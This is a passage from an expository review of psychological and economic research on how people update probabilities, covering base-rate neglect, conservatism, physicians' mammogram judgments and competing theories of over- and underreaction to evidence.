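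The comparison between the two cab problems is imperfect because they require different assumptions. To infer the chance that a Blue cab was in the accident from the number of cabs, participants must assume that the two companies' cabs are equally accident-prone and equally likely to be out that night. The accident version requires them to assume less. Participants who doubted the assumption would have some reason to give the number of cabs less weight, but hardly any reason to ignore it.

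Bar-Hillel's broader explanation was that people ignore base rates because they think they should. She argued that people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem. They ignore those that seem less relevant, however informative, and combine pieces only if they seem about equally relevant. Causal information and information about the particular case both seem relevant. She cites a study by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic in which participants chose between written arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the argument for the witness alone, although the correct argument, that both mattered, was among the options.

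Her account predicts that people will combine information once neither piece outranks the other. When a second witness contradicted the first in the cab problem, one being 80% accurate and the other 70%, about half of 27 participants said 55%, midway between what each witness implied. They could handle two sources of uncertainty, although they averaged them where they should have multiplied, and still left out the base rate. (The correct answer is 23%.)

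She also got people to use the base rate, either by making it more specific or by making the evidence less specific. In an example of the first, a problem about two motors in a pumping station, motor A had caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%, and a test that was right four times in five pointed to B. The median answer was 40%. In an example of the second, a cab problem without an eyewitness, the victim had heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs carried. The median answer was 48%.

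These medians are close to the correct 41%, but they don't show that people reasoned correctly, because the answers were widely scattered and a median can be near the right figure when few individual answers are. Bar-Hillel ran four more problems with the same structure as the motor problem, and the medians for all five ranged from 38% to 75%. So making a base rate specific to the case gets people to use it in some problems but barely does in others. She acknowledged that she had no theory of what makes information seem relevant, and she did not ask her participants to rate its relevance.

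### Complete neglect is rare in abstract problems

Researchers devised the engineer, cab and suicide problems to expose a bias, so these problems are a poor guide to how common it is. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, tested a much wider range of problems. Their 291 online participants learned the chance that a computer would pick the left of two boxes, the share of red balls in each box, and the colour of one ball drawn from the chosen box. Each of the three percentages could be anything from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, which makes 729 combinations. Every participant judged 30 of these combinations, once for a red ball and once for a blue one.

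Only 5% of the answers matched complete neglect of the base rate, and 12% matched Bayes' theorem. Another 25% lay between the two, which is partial neglect. The remaining 57% lay outside that range. About 19% of all answers repeated the prior, as if the ball gave no information.

Conservatism puts answers among the 57%, so it would be a mistake to dismiss that group as noise. In the rain example, the person who underweighted only the forecast said 30%, which is outside the range from 43% (Bayes' theorem) to 75% (complete base-rate neglect). Repeating the prior is the extreme form of conservatism.

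Kong and colleagues also estimated a prior weight (d) for each person. The average was 0.45, with clusters around 0, 0.6 and 1. The typical person therefore gave the base rate a bit less than half the weight Bayes' theorem requires, and a minority gave it none. These estimates assume an evidence weight (c) of 1, which many participants did not have. But because the priors varied independently of the boxes' contents, this assumption should not bias the estimates of d.

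Kong and colleagues offer two reasons why complete neglect was much rarer in their study than in the cab problem. They did not select their problems for producing it, and their problems did not include a story. Earlier work suggests that stories make neglect worse.

### Physicians and mammograms

The most famous figures in this literature come from medicine. *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) examined how physicians decide whether to biopsy a woman's breast mass. Suppose a physician puts the chance of cancer at 1% before a mammogram. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and gives a false positive for 9.6% of women without cancer. If the result is positive, how likely is the woman to have cancer?

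The prior odds of cancer are 1/99 and the likelihood ratio for a positive test is 79.2/9.6, or 8.25, so the posterior odds are 1/12, a probability of 7.7%. Among 1,000 women with these prior odds, about 8 of the 10 with cancer would test positive, and so would 95 of the 990 without it. About 95 of 100 physicians reportedly put the probability at around 75%.

The sample was informal, so the 95 is better read as "nearly all" than as a measurement. Retellings have also changed the case. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, the detection rate is 80% and the woman has had a screening mammogram, with no mention of a mass.

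Eddy thought that the physicians had confused the probability of a positive test given cancer, which is 79.2%, with the probability of cancer given a positive test. He did not attribute their answers to a failure to weigh the base rate. A physician who ignored the base rate but used both test results correctly would have posterior odds of 8.25 and answer 89%. An answer of 75% is closer to the detection rate of 79.2%, which supports Eddy's explanation. A physician who merely repeats the detection rate has ignored the false positives as well as the base rate. When Gigerenzer put a similar question to 24 doctors, only four came close to the correct answer, according to Pannell Discussions' *Reasoning with probabilities* (2011). The most common answer by far was 90%, although 99.2% of the women did not have cancer.

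A better-documented survey, which Tversky and Kahneman describe, suggests the same weakness but does not settle its cause. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two co-workers questioned 20 attending physicians, 20 junior doctors and 20 fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. They described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%, and asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease. If the test misses no cases, the answer is 2%, and 11 of the 60 gave it. Almost half said 95%. Complete neglect of the base rate produces that answer, since the likelihood ratio is 20, but so does taking a 5% false-positive rate to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong. The average answer was 56%, which means that many of the others reasoned in some other way and that no single error explains all the wrong answers.

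In practice, doctors are not given the base rate and have to estimate it themselves, and their estimate may be wrong. In 2021 Daniel Morgan and colleagues published a survey of 553 American practitioners, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. The median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, when the evidence supported 3% to 9%. But the practitioners' estimate before the test was also too high, at 5% against a true figure of 0.2% or 0.3%. With Eddy's test, someone who started at 5% and applied Bayes' theorem correctly would arrive at 30%. Much of their error therefore came from starting with the wrong prior rather than from underweighting it.

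Clinical experience can help people take base rates into account in a way that written problems do not. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported on nine physicians who had examined more than 1,500 patients with coughs and estimated each one's chance of pneumonia. The physicians' judgments of which symptoms were better signs of pneumonia matched the symptoms' actual predictive value in that clinic. Predictive value depends on how rare the disease is, so the physicians appeared to take its rarity into account. However, their estimates for individual patients were much too high.

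### Counts in place of percentages

Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that percentages make these problems hard. They reasoned that people who learn from experience meet cases one at a time and can keep a tally, so a problem stated in tallies, which they called natural frequencies, should be easier. In this version of the mammogram problem, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without cancer. Therefore, 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer.

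Presenting problems in natural frequencies does help, but most answers are still wrong. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

The gain from natural frequencies also doesn't show that people can weigh a base rate, because the counts already include it. There are only 8 true positives because only 10 of the women had cancer. The solver has to pick out the right two numbers and add them, but doesn't have to combine a prior with a likelihood ratio. Natural frequencies are therefore useful for explaining a test result to a patient, but they reveal little about what people do with a prior.

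Kahneman and Tversky also questioned whether keeping a tally from experience works as well as Gigerenzer supposed. They cited a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, in which people diagnosed 250 patients from their symptoms and learned after each one whether they had been right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, they estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rarer disease, and answered as if the two diseases had been equally common.

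## When people revise too little and when too much

Conservatism and base-rate neglect are compatible if people underweight both the evidence (c below 1) and the prior (d below 1). Benjamin estimated both weights in a meta-analysis of 16 papers. In these experiments, people saw a whole sample at once and judged which of two containers it had come from. The containers had mirror-image proportions, such as 70:30 and 30:70.

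He estimated c from the problems with equal priors, where d has no effect, by measuring how steeply people's log odds rose with the correct log odds. To estimate d, he also used the problems with unequal priors. He subtracted the revision people typically make on such evidence from their log odds and compared what was left with the log prior odds.

| Weight | All experiments | Experiments that paid for accuracy |
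|---|---|---|
| c, samples of all sizes | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| c, single draws only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| d | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Every figure is below 1, so on average people underweight both the evidence and the prior. The individual experiments agree less about priors. Of seven that varied them, five found that people underused them and two found the opposite. The lowest figure, 0.20, exaggerates how conservative people are in ordinary problems. It is the slope of a line fitted to samples of all sizes, and the problems with overwhelming evidence, where people fall furthest short of Bayes' theorem, lower the slope most.

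### One set of weights, two opposite errors

The estimates from paid experiments roughly reproduce both classic results. In Edwards's problem of eight red chips and four blue, the likelihood ratio is about 30. Raising it to the power c = 0.38 reduces it to 3.6. The resulting answer is 78%, which is close to what most people say and well below the correct 97%.

The cab problem has a single piece of evidence, so the c for single draws applies. It reduces the witness's likelihood ratio from 4 to 3.3, while a d of 0.43 raises the prior odds from 0.18 to 0.47. Together they predict an answer of 61%, compared with the correct 41%. With the same c and full use of the base rate, the predicted answer would be 37%, so the predicted overreaction comes entirely from neglect of the base rate. People usually answer 80%, however, so weights from abstract experiments explain the direction of the error but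 only about half of its size.

If the same witness says the cab was Green, the colour of 85% of the city's cabs, the correct answer is 96%. These weights give only 87%, so the person who revised too much on hearing "Blue" now revises too little.

Supporting evidence can even make people less confident. In a 1992 experiment by Griffin and Tversky, which Benjamin describes, one hypothesis had a prior of 90%, and participants saw ten draws, each with a 60% chance of favouring whichever hypothesis was true. The median answer was 70% when six of the ten draws favoured the more likely hypothesis, and 85% when seven did. Both answers were below the 90% prior, though Bayes' theorem gives 95% and 98%.

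James Shanteau and a co-worker found a smaller drop when participants received no new evidence. After seeing two beads, participants put the probability of one box at 69.9% on average. The experimenter then drew a "sample" of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. Benjamin infers that the act of updating itself leads people to discount their earlier beliefs.

Base-rate neglect can look like conservatism if people discount their earlier belief every time they update. Suppose someone applies the single-draw weights again after each chip from a 70:30 bag. The first red chip takes them to 67% and the second to 74%, but no number of red chips would take them past 78%, because each new chip weakens the effect of all the earlier ones.

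Benjamin therefore thinks it more useful to ask when people update too much than whether they do. He concludes that they usually update too little, with three exceptions. First, base-rate neglect makes them update too much when the prior is extreme and the evidence contradicts it. Second, they may update too much when the evidence agrees with what they already believe, because some people read ambiguous or mixed evidence as support. This tendency works against base-rate neglect, and Benjamin knows of no experiment that tests the two against each other. Third, they update too much when the two hypotheses predict nearly the same data, which makes the evidence weak.

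### Strong impressions and weak evidence

Griffin and Tversky had proposed an explanation for this in the same 1992 paper, *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how much it should count. *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky's 1992 report to the US Air Force, gave the example of a letter of recommendation, where the strength is the letter's warmth and the weight is the writer's credibility. People form an impression from the strength and then adjust too little for the weight, so they are overconfident when a gushing letter comes from an unreliable writer.

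For a sample of chips, strength is the proportion of one colour and weight is the sample size. Under Bayes' theorem, only the surplus of one colour over the other matters. The surplus equals its share of the sample multiplied by the sample size, so a Bayesian is equally sensitive to both factors. If the containers are 60:40 and 40:60, samples of 3 out of 3 and 10 out of 17 both leave a surplus of three, and both justify an answer of 77%.

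Participants were still less confident with the larger samples. Across all twelve problems, they overreacted to samples of 3 and 5 and underreacted to samples of 9, 17 and 33. Griffin and Tversky estimated a sensitivity of 0.81 to the proportion and 0.31 to the sample size, where a Bayesian would have 1 for both. Benjamin's larger collection gives similar figures, 0.85 and 0.41.

Another of their experiments varied the alternative hypothesis. Participants judged how likely it was that a source produced a certain result 60% of the time rather than at a lower rate, which was either 25% or 50%. When the alternative was 25%, seven such results in twelve justified an answer of 95%, but the median answer was 60%. When the alternative was 50%, the same seven justified only 54%, and the median answer was 55%. With ten results in twelve, people were too cautious against the 25% alternative (90% instead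 of 99.9%) and too confident against the 50% alternative (85% instead of 80%). Participants seem to have considered mainly how well the sample fitted the 60% hypothesis and hardly considered how well it fitted the alternative.

The theory also covers base-rate neglect if the prior counts as weight, but this flexibility is a weakness because the theory does not specify in advance what counts as strength in a new problem. Overreaction to very small samples is not a reliable finding. In Benjamin's data, the average c is 0.98 for samples of three and 1.06 for samples of five, neither clearly different from 1. When Antoniou, Harrison, Lau and Read repeated the experiment with fuller payment and allowed for participants' attitudes to risk, they found underreaction at every sample size.

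### Where overreaction begins

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, start from the idea that people usually know whether news should raise or lower their estimate, but are unsure by how much. If people know that their sense of the news's strength is imprecise, it is reasonable for them to shift their judgement of that strength towards a moderate value.

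Suppose, as an extreme case, that someone sees a card from one of two mirror-image decks and cannot tell how lopsided the decks are, so they treat every card as if it came from 60:40 decks. They will always answer 60%, which is too high if the decks are 55:45 and far too low if they are 90:10. Real participants have a rough idea of the composition, so their answers should rise with the strength of the evidence, but too slowly.

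Augenblick and colleagues tested this on 500 people. A green deck held more spades than diamonds, and a purple deck held more diamonds than spades. Participants saw one card and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits to make the card stronger or weaker evidence. Almost everyone revised in the right direction. People underreacted to strong cards, about as much as in earlier studies, and overreacted when the card's suit made up less than 60% of the deck it was more likely to come from. They treated the weakest cards as twice as strong as they were.

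Earlier researchers had little chance of seeing this. Augenblick and colleagues note that in every paper in Benjamin's survey where people received a single symmetric signal, the signal was right at least 60% of the time. The general finding of underreaction therefore depends partly on which problems experimenters chose.

The pattern was stronger among people who were less sure of their answers or had less practice at the task, as expected if uncertainty about the strength of the evidence causes the pattern. A follow-up experiment with priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 produced the same pattern and modest base-rate neglect. The cab witness is right 80% of the time, well above the 60% threshold, so this account predicts that people will underreact to the testimony itself. The strength of the evidence therefore cannot explain why they overreact in the cab problem.

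To test people on something other than decks of cards, the researchers asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning at different points in a hypothetical game. A basket early in the game is weak evidence of who will win, while one near the end can decide the result. Compared with an outside statistical estimate, the fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching from one to the other in the third.

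In real markets nobody knows the correct probability, so Augenblick and colleagues used the fact that, for any Bayesian, the movement in beliefs equals the fall in uncertainty on average. They measured movement by adding up the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty by the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no question with probability p. A price that goes from 50% to 60% and back has a movement of 0.02 and no fall in uncertainty. This can occasionally happen to a Bayesian, but if it happens constantly, traders are reacting to news that contains little information.

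The researchers applied this test to more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak. They moved too little or about the right amount when the outcome was close. For the options, this change happened about two weeks before expiry.

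The market results are less direct than the card results because time remaining is a proxy for the strength of the news, and prices reflect traders' appetite for risk as well as their beliefs. They are still useful because they show the same reversal when people have real money at stake.

### When strength is not enough

Evidence usually has several features that determine its strength, and the pattern can fail when people neglect more than one of them. In a working paper, *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) propose that people start from what experience has taught them to expect and adjust only for the features they attend to. Neglecting one feature can then make them too sensitive to another, so that they overreact to both weak and strong evidence. The paper's experiments support this model.

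A person might notice the proportion of red chips in a sample but treat every sample as if it had nine chips. Say the sample is equally likely to come from a container that is 60% red or one that is 40% red. Two red chips out of three should make this person 60% confident that the sample came from the mostly red container, and three out of three should make them 77% confident. They will instead say 77% and 97%, overreacting both times. They would underreact to the same proportions in samples much larger than nine.

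The number of hypotheses also matters. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) replicated the usual underreaction with two equally likely bags and then added more bags. With three, most participants overreacted at every strength of evidence tested, and overreaction kept growing up to eleven bags. The researchers attribute this to limited attention. When there are many possibilities, people concentrate on the one that the evidence most resembles. For example, suppose an asset is equally likely to be any of five types, which have a 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% chance of rising in price. Seeing the price rise should increase the probability that the asset is the best type only from 20% to 28%, but people think mainly of that type and so overestimate its probability.

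This explanation combines something close to Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness with a general imprecision that makes people cautious. When there are only two hypotheses, focusing on one distorts people's judgments less, and the caution has the larger effect. Most of the bookbag-and-poker-chip experiments had exactly two hypotheses, which may be another reason why their results tended to show conservatism.

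### The same numbers as urns and as cabs

Edwards asked participants about chips, while Kahneman and Tversky asked about people and cabs, usually with different numbers. In *How People Use Statistics* (2025), Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues used the same numbers for both kinds of problem. In the urn version, a computer has a 25% chance of picking urn A, where 80% of the balls are green, and a 75% chance of picking urn B, where 20% are green. It then draws a green ball. In the cab version, 25% of cabs are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports seeing a Green cab. The correct probability that the ball came from urn A is 57%, as is the probability that the cab was Green.

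Answers to the urn problem clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. The average was 52%, which looks like mild conservatism, but hardly anyone gave that answer. A person who did, and who used the prior in full, would have a c of 0.85, almost exactly Benjamin's estimate for single draws. With the cab wording, many more people said 80%, the cluster at 50% nearly disappeared, and the average rose above the correct answer.

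Each cluster matches an extreme pair of weights. People who say 25% repeat the prior (c = 0, d = 1), people who say 80% repeat the reliability of the evidence (c = 1, d = 0), and people who say 50% use neither. If a group split equally among the three, its average would be 52%, though no member had combined the two numbers. This is a serious objection to treating average weights as a description of how people think. A c of 0.85 suggests someone who slightly discounts the evidence, but the group may consist of people who ignore it and people who rely on it alone. Benjamin claims only that his estimates summarize average error, and they remain a fair summary of it.

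The bonus rule may have sharpened the clusters. Participants earned a bonus if they came within five percentage points of the correct answer, so someone torn between 25% and 80% had nothing to gain from answering in between. But the rule was the same for both wordings, so it cannot explain why people moved from one cluster to another. Also, not everyone ignores one of the numbers completely, since a quarter of the answers in Kong and colleagues' experiment showed only partial neglect of the base rate.

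Bordalo and colleagues explain the clusters by selective attention. A problem has several features, such as which urn the computer picked and whether the ball's colour matches the urn's. People represent each hypothesis by the features that stand out and use only the numbers attached to them. Someone who attends only to the choice of urn answers 25%, and someone who attends only to the match answers 80%. Only someone who attends to both has a reason to combine the two numbers. A feature stands out if it sharply favours one hypothesis (contrast) or if the wording draws attention to it (prominence). In the cab problem, the witness names a colour, which makes the match between report and cab prominent.

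They tested this by asking participants how they had solved the problem and which features they had considered. People who overreacted were more likely to mention only the evidence, and people who gave the Bayesian answer were more likely to mention both the evidence and the base rate. They then rewrote the urn problem to emphasise the match between the ball and the urn. More people answered 80%, and this change accounted for almost the whole difference between the urn and cab problems.

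The same theory explains why natural frequencies help, since counts make it harder to overlook either the base rate or the reliability. It also led the researchers to discover a new error. When the question left out the alternative hypothesis, many people multiplied the base rate by the reliability and gave the product as their answer. With the numbers above, that gives 20%, which is below the prior, even though the evidence should have raised the estimate.

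Putting a problem in a story does not always make people react more strongly to evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) compared an urn problem with the same problem set in a fictional story, using a measure of reaction on which a Bayesian scores 1 and higher values mean overreaction. Participants whose answers best fitted an ordinary updating rule scored 2.1 with urns and 1.7 with a plain story, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 3.3 when the story included clues that carried no information. A second group, who fitted a different rule, scored about 2.1 in all three versions. These results suggest that a story's effect depends on which details it draws attention to, as Bordalo and colleagues would expect. They also show that people do not always underreact in urn problems.

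### Watching samples or reading about them

In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) see another difference between the two research traditions, in how participants received information. In 1967, Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and judged people to be fairly good intuitive statisticians. Seven years later, Tversky and Kahneman argued that people rely on a few error-prone rules of thumb. Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments and found that written scenarios had largely replaced tasks in which people learned from a series of observations. Edwards had trained in the study of perception, where participants respond to long runs of stimuli, and he ran his chip experiments similarly. A participant in the cab problem, by contrast, reads one paragraph and gives one answer. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue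 that removing the chance to learn made people look less competent.

The shift from experience to description is well documented, but its effect on the conclusions is harder to establish because researchers changed their problems at the same time. Edwards's participants watched chips being drawn one after another and were still conservative. Both problems in the experiment by Bordalo and colleagues were written descriptions, so the shift cannot explain why the answers differed.

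Experience also teaches people less than one might hope. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) gave participants repeated feedback on a problem that produces base-rate neglect, and the neglect persisted. Some of what participants did learn, such as that the base rate matters, carried over in part to new problems. In an earlier experiment that Benjamin describes, Donnell and Du Charme told people the correct answer after each of 60 chip problems. The participants' conservatism vanished, mostly within the first ten problems. But when they moved on to a problem that untrained people get right, they overreacted, because they had learned to give more extreme answers without learning to weigh evidence.

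### Predictions that separate the accounts

In all of these explanations, people respond too little to some of the relevant numbers, so whether they revise too little or too much depends on the problem. The explanations differ on which problems produce which error.

A single weak card can help test the two explanations. Suppose each of two decks has a prior of 50%, and the card's suit makes up 55% of the more likely deck. The correct answer is then 55%, the same as the reliability of the evidence. Someone who attends to only one number will say 50% or 55%, so the attention theory in its simplest form cannot produce an average above 55%. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overestimate with cards this weak, which fits much better with the theory that they are unsure how strong the evidence is.

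Experiments that change a problem's wording but keep its numbers the same favour the attention theory. Many people treat an 80% reliable witness differently from a ball drawn from an urn that is 80% green, and uncertainty about how strong the evidence is does not obviously explain the difference.

The theories also make different predictions about stronger evidence. If people shade their estimates towards a middling strength, their answers should fall further short of the Bayesian answer as the evidence improves. If strong evidence captures attention, more people should give its reliability as their answer and forget the base rate. Bordalo and colleagues found that more people did this when the reliability went up. The two effects can occur together, since one lowers c and the other lowers d. Averaging people's answers would hide both effects, so a proper test has to vary the prior, the strength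 of the evidence and the wording together, and look at each person's answers separately.
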